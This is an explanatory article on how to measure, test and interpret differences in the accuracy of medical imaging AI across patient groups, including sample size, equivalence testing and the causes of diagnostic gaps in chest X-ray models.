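Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients, and only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. Even a large test set can therefore give an imprecise estimate for a subgroup. The Stanford test set in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* had 22,281 X-rays, of which 1,696 showed a collapsed lung. Among those 1,696, the AI's sensitivity for an enlarged heart was 39%, give or take 25 percentage points. Most test sets are much smaller. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reports a median of 500 images. If a group makes up a tenth of such a set and a tenth of the group has the disease, the estimate of the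 AI's sensitivity for that group rests on five images.

Several images of one patient also carry less information than images of several patients. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays on 3,273 examinations from 708 patients at a Canadian hospital network. Among patients whom they classified as Black from their surnames, 51 examinations were of people with obstructed airways, and the AI flagged 82% of them. The interval would be about 70% to 90% if these examinations came from 51 separate people, and wider if some people were examined more than once.

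Nashnoush and colleagues instead used a bootstrap that resampled whole patients. They drew patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recomputed the sensitivity, and did this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 52% to 100%. This interval is much wider because patients averaged more than four examinations each.

### Telling two groups apart

Comparing two groups takes more patients than describing one, because both measurements are uncertain. Walston and colleagues work through an example in which an AI for tuberculosis has a sensitivity of 95% in one sex and 85% in the other. The number of people with tuberculosis needed in each group is

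*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities and *p* is their average, 90%. The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a gap when none exists at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability that the study detects the gap if it exists, at 80%. The bracket comes to 0.832 + 0.351 = 1.183, and dividing its square, 1.40, by 0.1² gives 140 people with tuberculosis in each group. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex.

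This is the usual formula for comparing two proportions, although Walston and colleagues call it the Wilson confidence interval equation. Their calculation gives the number of patients needed to detect a 10-point gap. The label could lead readers to think that number is enough to detect a 5-point gap, because the paper describes the target as 90% with a "half-width" of 5%. Detecting a gap between 92.5% and 87.5% takes about 563 people with the disease in each group, or about 5,600 patients of each sex at the same prevalence.

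The review applied the formula to 21 datasets that researchers had used to test tuberculosis products, and found that 14 of them (67%) probably had too few patients to compare the sexes. The total number of patients was a poor guide to whether a dataset was large enough. One dataset had 5,887 people, but only 0.3% of them, about 16 people, had tuberculosis. At that prevalence, the comparison would need 51,489 people of each sex. Another dataset had only 929 people but was large enough if sensitivity was 90%, because half of them had tuberculosis.

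These results are for a 10-point gap. Only two of the 21 datasets are large enough for a 5-point gap around 90%, and both come from the screening centres in Dhaka. A 5-point gap could still matter, since it means missing 12.5% of cases in one sex and 7.5% in the other.

Adding patients to the larger group, even an unlimited number, can reduce the number needed in the smaller group by only about half. A sample that is large enough overall may also still include too few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Developing it requires at least 511 participants by a standard calculation, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

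### "No significant difference"

Suppose an AI's true sensitivity is 95% in one group and 85% in another, so it misses cases three times as often in the second group. A study with 50 people with the disease in each group has about 38% power to detect this difference. Roughly six in ten such studies would therefore report no significant difference, and smaller studies would do so more often.

Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend equivalence testing instead. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept. They then compute a 90% confidence interval for the gap and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the AI is worse in the group by more than the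 margin and the other that it is better by more than the margin.

The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to invented results.

| People with the disease in each group | Sensitivities | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% and 90% | −7.4 to 11.4 | No | Too few patients to tell |
| 1,000 | 92% and 90% | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Equivalent |
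| 5,000 | 92% and 90% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | A real gap, but an acceptable one |
| 1,000 | 92% and 84% | 5.6 to 10.4 | Yes | An unacceptable gap |

A conventional test gives the same result for the first two rows, but only the second is evidence that the AI works about equally well in both groups. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, a study needs about 617 people with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the two sensitivities are within 5 percentage points of each other.

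The margin is a medical choice. Watson and colleagues calculate with ratios between 0.80 and 1.25, based on a guideline for American employers, but they warn against adopting this range for medicine. An AI that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another has a ratio of 0.80, and they consider that gap probably unacceptable. They suggest asking doctors how many more missed cancers per 100 they would tolerate in one group than in the other. If the answer is five, the ratio in this example must be at least 90/95, or about 0.95.

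Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on whether researchers compare sensitivities or miss rates. If an AI's sensitivity is 75% in one group and 90% in another, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the employers' margin. But the same AI misses 25% of cases in the first group and 10% in the second, a ratio of 2.5, which is far outside it. In one of Watson and colleagues' scenarios, showing equivalence takes 1,230 patients if the researchers compare sensitivities and 11,067 if they compare miss rates. A manufacturer could therefore make the test easier to pass by comparing sensitivities. A margin in percentage points avoids this, because the gap between the two groups is 15 points either way.

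Nashnoush and colleagues tested for both difference and equivalence in 54 comparisons between groups defined by age, sex and surname. They found 13 significant differences. For example, sensitivity was 43% in patients they classified as Asian and 75% in those they classified as White. None of the 54 comparisons showed equivalence within 0.05, so the other 41 were inconclusive. The nine comparisons of the positive likelihood ratio had almost no chance of showing equivalence, because the ratio was 2.46 overall and a margin of 0.05 allowed a change of only about 2%.

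If only a loss of accuracy matters, researchers can test for non-inferiority, which ignores the upper limit. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* allowed a loss of up to 5 points when AI replaced the second human reader. Overall, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with AI (interval −0.7 to 3.2), so the AI passed. For women scanned on Siemens machines, the interval was −14.3 to 0, which is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss nearly three times the allowed 5 points.

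### Many groups and many false alarms

Testing many groups produces false alarms even when an AI works equally well in all of them. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If 20 groups each have 20 people with the disease and the true sensitivity is 90% in every group, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 75% or less by chance alone.

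The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. Holm's version is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Holm's limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant, whereas only the first would be significant under Bonferroni's limit of 0.0125 for every comparison.

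Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, detecting the gap between 95% and 85% takes about 267 people with the disease in each group instead of 140. For a safety check, missing a real gap may be worse than investigating a false one, so it makes sense to correct strictly before announcing that an AI fails in a group, but to treat gaps found without correction as reasons to collect more data. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to bound the gaps in all groups at once. Researchers can use these bounds to flag groups where a model does badly and to certify groups where it does well enough.

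Another common error is to test each group separately and conclude that the benefit differs because it is significant in only one. Suppose an AI's sensitivity for cancer is 6 percentage points higher than radiologists' in men (confidence interval 2 to 10) and 4 points higher in women (−2 to 10). The benefit is significant only in men. But a test of interaction, which compares the two benefits directly, gives a difference of 2 points (about −5 to 9), so there is no good evidence that the benefit differs by sex.

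When a study is split into two equal subgroups, detecting a difference between them (an interaction) as large as the overall effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect, because the standard error is twice as large. Halving the number of patients multiplies the standard error in each subgroup by √2, and subtracting one subgroup's result from the other's multiplies it by √2 again.

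### A toolbox for subgroup tests

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes free software that automates much of this work for medical images. The user supplies the AI's outputs, the correct diagnoses and whatever is recorded about the patients, and sets a minimum group size. The software computes results for each group and combination of groups, with Wilson intervals for measures such as sensitivity. It applies Holm's correction and highlights the groups with the largest and most statistically convincing gaps.

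To test a gap, meval uses a method from *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020). The software shuffles the group labels among the patients many times and recomputes the gap each time. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method divides each gap by its standard error, which keeps the test valid when the groups differ in other ways, such as how common the disease is.

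The software compares each group with patients who differ from it in every defining trait. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leave out younger men and older women. This reduces the number of tests, but a gap could come from age alone, sex alone or the combination. Finding out which would require a test of interaction.

In one of the paper's two case studies, an AI for skin cancer had significantly different accuracy across groups but no significant differences in AUROC. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to how common cancer was in each group. That is plausible, but finding no significant difference in AUROC doesn't show that the AI ranks lesions equally well in every group. The software tests for differences, so a user who wants to show equivalence has to set a margin and check the intervals against it.

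### Borrowing strength from other groups

Separate estimates for many small groups exaggerate the differences between them, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes. Partial pooling reduces this by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = *w* × group's result + (1 − *w*) × overall result

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

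Here *τ* measures how much true sensitivity varies between groups, and *σ*²/*n* is the squared standard error of the group's result. Suppose overall sensitivity is 90%, *τ* is 5 points, and the AI finds 14 of 20 cases in one group (70%). With *σ*² = 0.9 × 0.1, the weight *w* is 0.36 and the estimate is 83%. If the AI had found 140 of 200, *w* would be 0.85 and the estimate 73%, closer to the group's own result because a larger sample makes that result more precise.

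Pooling can also use the traits that groups share. Even if a study has few women over 80 with pacemakers, a regression can estimate the effect of each trait from all the patients who have it, then combine the effects. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that a method of this kind was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, and was reliable even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

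Pooling can hide the group a safety check is meant to find. If the true sensitivity in the group of 20 is 70%, the pooled estimate will on average be about 13 points too high. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results and found that, in very small groups, heavy pooling made the intervals more reliable but increased the error of the estimates when the group differed from those it borrowed from. Researchers should therefore report the raw count, such as 14 of 20, beside the pooled estimate.

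### Can rare groups ever be tested?

If a group makes up 1% of patients and a tenth of its members have the disease, finding 140 cases takes 140,000 patients, more than most studies will recruit. This is a good reason not to demand a precise comparison for every group, but it doesn't justify leaving rare groups untested.

A doctor may only need to know that an AI finds at least 80% of cases in one subgroup, which takes fewer patients to show than equal performance in two. If the AI's true sensitivity is 90%, a study of about 107 people in that subgroup who have the disease has an 80% chance of showing this.

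Researchers can also pool data from several hospitals, since a meta-analysis does not need each dataset to be large enough alone. Walston and colleagues describe the 14 small tuberculosis datasets as underpowered for meta-analysis, but the five smallest, all from one publication, contain about 380 people with tuberculosis and nearly equal numbers of men and women. Together they could probably supply the 140 cases needed for each sex. Pooling works only if the studies report counts for each group and tested the same version of the software at the same threshold. Researchers should also compare the groups within each hospital before combining the results, so that differences between hospitals aren't mistaken for differences between patient groups.

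A third option is enriched sampling, in which researchers deliberately include more cases from small groups. Sutariya and Petersen selected a test set of 1,757 chest X-rays from 41,168, aiming for 35 examples of each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. This gives small groups far more weight than a random sample would, but 35 cases is still few. If an AI found 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 78% to 97%.

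Enrichment doesn't distort sensitivity if researchers choose the group's cases at random, but it does if they pick the clearest ones. For patients with several X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen kept one with the most disease labels, which probably made their test set harder than ordinary practice. After enrichment, researchers also have to recalculate the positive predictive value using the clinic's prevalence.

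*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a 2023 review, describes two acceptable approaches. Manufacturers can recruit enough patients for a precise result in each group, or they can report each group's result with its confidence interval. For the rarest groups, only the second may be possible. For example, if an AI detected a disease in all ten situs inversus patients who had it, the manufacturer can report 10 of 10, with an interval of 72% to 100%.

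## Where gaps between groups come from, and what changing the data does

A large enough study can show that an AI is less accurate in women than in men, but developers need to know the cause before they can fix the gap. In an invented example, an AI finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in men and 80 of 100 in women. The table lists five causes that could each produce these figures.

| Cause | How it could produce the gap | Remedy |
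|---|---|---|
| Too few training cases | The AI learned from few X-rays of women | Add X-rays of women to the training data |
| A shortcut | The AI relies on chest drains, and more of the men have one | Train the AI to tell a drain from a collapsed lung |
| Worse labels | Eleven of the 100 women have normal lungs and a wrong label | Have experts relabel the X-rays |
| Harder cases | More of the women have a small collapse, which is harder to see | Improve the images or add a second test |
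| Uneven sampling in the test set | The men came from intensive care and the women from a clinic with milder cases | Re-weight the results or collect a better test set |

If the labels are wrong and the AI cleared all 11 women with normal lungs, it found 80 of the 89 real cases, or 90%, the same rate as in men.

Harder cases in one group and uneven sampling can produce the same gap in sensitivity. If an AI finds 95% of large collapses and 70% of small ones, and 80% of the men's collapses in a study are large but only 40% of the women's, its sensitivity is 90% in men and 80% in women. If women at the hospital also have smaller collapses than men, a larger share of theirs will go undiagnosed. If the difference in size arose only because the researchers recruited men and women in different places, the gap will disappear when doctors use the AI.

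Adding X-rays of women fixes the first problem and may do nothing about the others.

All five causes occur in practice. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, a 2024 review, gives dense breasts as an example of harder cases. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* illustrates label bias with algorithms that choose patients for extra care. Developers trained them to predict future health costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care, so the algorithms underestimated their needs.

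### Training data and test data

People often call a dataset "representative" without saying whether it is for training, which shapes what an AI learns, or for testing, which determines what researchers can claim about it. In most studies, the training and test data are random parts of one collection. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 article, argues against this because test data should match the patients on whom doctors will use the AI, and a random part of the same collection may not.

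Researchers can still oversample a small group in a test set, provided they re-weight the overall results to match the real patient population. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients with a disease but 50% of those in the test set, and sensitivity is 80% in the group and 90% in everyone else. The unweighted sensitivity in the test set is 85%, but the sensitivity across the hospital's patients is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 90%, or 89.5%.

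No such rule applies to training data. A training set that mirrors the hospital's patients may contain too few from the group for the AI to learn from, so developers may want to over-sample the group here too. But if they add mostly sick patients from that group, the AI can learn to treat belonging to the group as a sign of disease.

### The ratio of men to women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on sets of NIH chest X-rays, labelled for 14 diseases, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They kept the number of images constant, and men and women had the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and confirmed the results with two other network designs and with the Stanford X-rays.

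Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women, and vice versa. With a quarter of the training images from the less common sex, average AUROC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Training on a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as training only on that sex.

A balanced training set contains half as many women as an all-female set of the same size. The networks must therefore have learned much of what they needed for reading women's X-rays from X-rays of men. Raising the share of women above half would probably help little.

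This is good evidence that leaving a group out does harm, but weaker evidence that including it produces equal accuracy. Olesen and colleagues point out that some differences between men and women in these results remained even when the training set was balanced, favouring men for some diseases and women for others.

### Missed disease in under-served groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied which sick patients an AI wrongly calls healthy. They trained networks separately on the NIH collection, the Stanford collection and MIMIC (371,858 X-rays from a Boston hospital), and also on all three combined (707,626 images). The label "no finding" meant that an X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a finding whom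 the AI labelled "no finding", and they used the same threshold for every patient.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the Stanford and combined data, where the researchers compared only age and sex, it was also highest in women and younger patients. In the NIH data, however, it was highest in men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only people with an illness that its institutes are studying, and its test set included few people over 80.

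Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. If the AI were simply worse at reading these patients' X-rays, both kinds of error should have increased, so the researchers concluded that it was selectively labeling these patients healthy. They suspected that it had learned this from doctors, who are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups.

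Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that ordinary differences between patients can produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. The figures were 9% and 21% for Black women, and 9% and 14% for Asian women.

An AI can often estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and this could affect its diagnosis. Suppose an image has features that are five times as common in people with no finding as in people with one. For a White woman over 40, the odds of no finding are 7 to 93 before considering these features and 35 to 93 after, a probability of 27%. For a younger White woman, the odds rise from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, a probability of 47%. If the AI calls a patient healthy when this probability is above 40%, it calls only the younger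 woman healthy. Both probabilities are correct, but even if doctors labelled every patient correctly, the AI will miss disease more often in younger women than in older women, and will raise fewer false alarms for younger women who are healthy.

Another result in the 2021 paper fits this explanation. Among patients the AI classified as healthy, women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people were less likely than older people to be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to the lower prevalence of disease in those groups.

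Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also argued in the paper that unequal underdiagnosis would be unfair even if prevalence explained it. This seems right, since a sick 25-year-old whom the AI sends home is not helped by the fact that most 25-year-olds are healthy. But a correct measurement of which patients the AI misses does not show whether it copied doctors' mistakes. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticised the study, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both criticisms.

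The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. If groups differ in age or in how common disease is, Bernhardt and colleagues suggest resampling the training data, weighting it differently or adjusting thresholds. If doctors overlooked disease in one group, none of these will help, because the AI is learning from wrong labels. Experts have to label the images again.

Wrong labels also make the test unreliable. Suppose 100 women have a disease and their doctors recorded it in only 80. An AI that copies the doctors will flag those 80 and score a sensitivity of 100%, although it misses 20 sick women. If an AI finds all 100, the other 20 will be counted as false alarms. When the same doctors' records supply both the training and the test labels, testing can therefore miss a real bias or make a fair AI look biased. Most labels in these collections came from software that extracts diagnoses from radiology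 reports. For "no finding" in the Stanford data, that software had an F1 score of only 0.76 when checked against radiologists. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is 1 for perfect labels.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference between races in how well chest X-ray models rank patients. The two results are compatible, because a shift in one group's scores can cause more errors at a shared threshold without changing the ranking, as happened with the pneumonia tool in older patients.

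### Is anatomy the reason?

Breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, so researchers had suspected that X-rays of women were harder to read. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the NIH and Stanford collections. Some patients had more than 180 X-rays, so the team used one per person, choosing an image that showed the disease if there was one. They trained networks on sets with no women, half women or only women, and tested them on equal numbers of each sex.

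In the NIH data, the AI was better at detecting a collapsed lung in men than in women whatever the training mix, even when it was trained only on women. In the Stanford data, the pattern was reversed. Women's anatomy is the same in both datasets, so it can't easily explain why the AI did better in men in one and in women in the other.

The researchers then cropped the bottom two-fifths off every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly in both sexes, but the gap remained. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so the test isn't clean, but the result doesn't support the breast-shadow explanation. The researchers also tested networks trained on each collection with images from the other. Large gaps for a collapsed lung appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network was trained on. The gap therefore seems to come from the NIH test images, and changing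 the training data would not remove it.

The chest drains that Olesen and colleagues studied may explain the reversal. In the NIH data, a larger share of men than women with a collapsed lung had a drain, which helps the AI find the men's cases. At Stanford, drains were almost equally common in men (50.5%) and women (50.2%) with a collapsed lung, so the shortcut mainly caused extra false alarms in men. The shortcut would favour men in the NIH data and women in the Stanford data, which matches what Weng and colleagues observed. Olesen and colleagues could test this directly only at Stanford, because the NIH drain labels covered only patients with a collapsed lung.

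Weng and colleagues also report that AUROC was much higher when they preferred images showing the disease than when they picked one image per patient at random. They interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong, but the spectrum effect could also explain it. With random picks, someone who had pneumonia in March can enter the healthy group through an X-ray from June. When images showing the disease are preferred, that person always counts as a pneumonia case, so the healthy group contains only people who never had a pneumonia label, and they are easier to tell from the sick.

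Sex gaps can also favor women. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports such a gap for brain scans.

### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Developers can also try to correct gaps by changing the training method. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several such changes by training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. The models covered four labels (no finding, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four ways of grouping patients (age, sex, race, and sex with race) and six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random starts.

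Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two kinds of correction, GroupDRO and DANN, could close this gap with little loss of AUROC. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the group with the largest errors. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the AI's internal features, and trains the AI to make that prediction fail.

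These corrections worked on other patients from the same Boston hospital. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but a small gap between groups in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient grouping, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was weakly positive for three more combinations, and 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age.

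A gap between groups can appear when a model is used at a new site. At Stanford, a model trained there to recognise X-rays with no finding wrongly cleared almost equal shares of sick men and sick women. In Boston, the share wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 in men, creating a gap of about three points that testing at Stanford could not have detected.

The researchers froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, sex or race from them. Models whose features allowed more accurate predictions tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported examples. When the researchers used only Boston data to choose a model for a new hospital, picking the one whose features were least predictive of these attributes gave smaller gaps than picking the one with the smallest gap in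 Boston.

This is useful advice, but it doesn't prove that the models used age or race as a shortcut. A model can store information it never uses, as Yang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. It can also use age correctly, as in the example of the younger and older women. The study's results show a drawback of preventing models from using age. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in missed disease between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85), meaning that the reliability of their probabilities differed more between those groups.

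### Models trained on images and reports

Some newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without any disease labels. To check for pneumonia, for example, a user supplies one sentence stating that the patient has it and another stating that the patient does not, and the software computes which sentence better matches the image. Because these models learn from doctors' descriptions, they could inherit whatever doctors failed to mention, even if they may be less likely to inherit labelling errors.

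In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models, CheXzero, on five collections and compared it with radiologists on two of them. On 666 Stanford images, the model's AUROC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, and it performed as well as the radiologists or better. But the gaps in how often disease was missed between men and women, older and younger patients, and Black and White patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists. A second model, KAD, gave similar results.

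The radiologists are a helpful comparison. If one group's X-rays were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have had a similar gap.

The size of the difference is much less certain than the paper suggests. About 5% of the Stanford collection comes from Black patients and under 3% from Black women. If the 666 test images have the same make-up, only about 36 show Black patients and 18 show Black women, and even fewer in each group show any one disease. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap results for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists. More repetitions would make such a p-value even smaller with the same patients.

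The Spanish results have the same weakness. The gap in missed cases between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between people over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, with a published confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed multiple nodules, so if half were of women, the interval should extend at least 12 points in each direction. The pattern across findings is harder to dismiss than any single figure, particularly for age.

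Learning from reports did not consistently make gaps larger or smaller than learning from labels. On Boston images, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model with nearly the same AUROC, but it generally had larger gaps on the other collections. Adding the patient's group to the sentences, as in "the female patient has pneumonia", narrowed the gaps for cloudy lungs and for "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

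The researchers also had three radiologists guess the age, sex and race of patients from 480 Boston X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, worse on age and little better than chance on race. A simple classifier using CheXzero's features had an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. A radiologist who reviews the AI's output therefore cannot easily tell when race has influenced it.

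### When unequal accuracy is not a fault

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that even a model that outputs the true probability of disease given its inputs will not generally be equally accurate in every group, because the groups differ in how common the disease is or in how it looks. This holds even with unlimited, representative data. A gap in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that an AI was badly trained.

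For diagnosis, their result agrees with van Amsterdam's. If groups differ only in how common the disease is, and the AI has no information about the group, sensitivity and specificity are the same across groups. If the AI can recognise the group, sensitivity and specificity can differ, as in the example of women over and under 40. If the disease looks different in one group, unequal sensitivity is to be expected whether or not the AI can recognise the group.

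To find out whether a known difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues re-weight the whole population to resemble the group. In the invented example of collapsed lungs, 120 patients have a large collapse, of whom 40 are women, and 80 have a small one, of whom 60 are women. Each patient gets a weight equal to the share of women among patients with that size of collapse:

- large: 120 × 40/120 = 40
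- small: 80 × 60/80 = 60

The re-weighted population has the women's mix, 40% large and 60% small. The AI's sensitivity in that population is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%. Its sensitivity in women is also 80%, so size explains the whole gap. If its sensitivity in women had been 74%, six percentage points of the gap would remain unexplained.

The remainder can be zero even if the AI is poor. The AI might find only 70% of small collapses because its developers trained it on few of them. That would hurt women more, and better training could fix it, but the calculation would still attribute the gap to size. Pfohl and colleagues make the same point and recommend publishing the re-weighted results alongside the ordinary ones. A developer could also check what sensitivity good radiologists achieve on small collapses, which would help show how much the AI could improve.

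Re-weighting also can't repair a dataset if both illness and group affect who gets into it. Suppose a hospital X-rays men with any chest pain but women only when the pain is severe. The dataset then contains no women with mild pain, so researchers can't use it to measure how the AI would do on them. They would need to know how the hospital chose its patients.

The theory covers any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, but Pfohl and colleagues tested it only on simulated data and American census records. In the census data, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but it helped much less in predicting who earned more than $50,000. Whether to include group membership therefore depends on the task, and census data can't show whether to include it in a model that reads X-rays.

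### Does balancing the data close the gap?

Gaps do arise when a group is missing from the training data. Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear loss in performance when one sex was absent and a smaller loss when it made up a quarter of the images. Balancing the data is a reasonable first step because it is simple, and Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of correction methods for chest X-rays in which it was among the most successful.

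Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset does not always close the gap in accuracy between them. In the NIH data, even training only on women did not make detection of a collapsed lung as accurate for women as for men. Balancing the numbers does not remove chest drains, wrong labels or differences between test patients.

A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have more disease in one sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment with photoacoustic images, which record the sound that tissue emits when a laser pulse warms it. The researchers trained an AI to detect narrowed arteries on four sets of images. The disease was equally common in men and women in the first set, twice as common in men in the second, five times as common in men in the third, and present only in men in the fourth. An AI trained on the fourth set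 could do well by recognising men, even if half of the images came from women. The researchers concluded that this kind of shortcut leads to sex bias, though their test group had only 40 people.

Closing a gap can also leave patients worse off. In the invented example, a hospital could equalise sensitivity at 80% by ignoring one in nine of the AI's correct flags in men. Ten more men would go undiagnosed, and no woman would benefit. Researchers call this levelling down. A training method that penalises gaps can have the same effect.

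Masroor and colleagues compared several correction methods on skin images and mammograms. The table gives average results when the methods used recorded groups such as age and sex. FaMI and FairCLIP-OT discourage differences between groups in the AI's internal features. FairDi trains a separate expert model for each group, then trains one shared model to imitate them all.

| Training method | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, worst group | Gap between best and worst group |
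|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
| FaMI | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.095 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.869 | 0.808 | 0.101 |
| FairDi | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.082 |

FaMI and FairCLIP-OT narrowed the gap, but the worst-off group did worse than with ordinary training. A developer who reported only the gap could present either method as an improvement. FairDi narrowed the gap more and raised accuracy in the worst-off group, so levelling down is avoidable. A hospital comparing two versions of a tool should look at each group's figures before the gap.

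Separate thresholds for each group are another option, but they have much the same drawbacks as thresholds by age, such as having few cases from which to set each one. Thresholds by race have a further difficulty, according to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, because people may describe their own race differently at different times.

### What public datasets record

Researchers can look for the causes of gaps between groups only if a dataset records the relevant facts, and few public collections do. *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, by Carey, covers a 2025 commentary led by the radiologist Paul Yi. The commentary draws on Yi's earlier audit of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, only 17% of which reported race or ethnicity. Carey applies the 17% to "study participants", but it probably refers to datasets, since four of 23 is 17%. Of the six chest X-ray collections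 that Yang and colleagues (2024) used, only the Boston and Stanford ones included race.

Even the Boston hospital's data include race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, which leaves out about 100,000 X-rays. The 2021 study's comparisons by race and insurance therefore cover only people who were very ill at some point, and may not hold for those who went home from the emergency department.

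Yi's group wants datasets to routinely include patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, as far as privacy rules allow. It also wants them to include the direction of the X-ray beam, the hospital, the scanner's make and model, and whether the patient was an inpatient. The experiments on sex gaps suggest that these additional details matter at least as much as the demographic ones.

Combining datasets from several countries raises another problem. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* notes, in its account of the same commentary, that categories of race and ethnicity do not necessarily carry over from one society to another. The label "Asian" in a Boston record, for example, is of little use for dividing patients in Hanoi into groups. Yi's group also suggests that software might one day generate artificial images to fill the gaps in datasets. That could make the number of images per group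 more equal, but software trained on few real X-rays from a group would have little information about how disease looks in that group.

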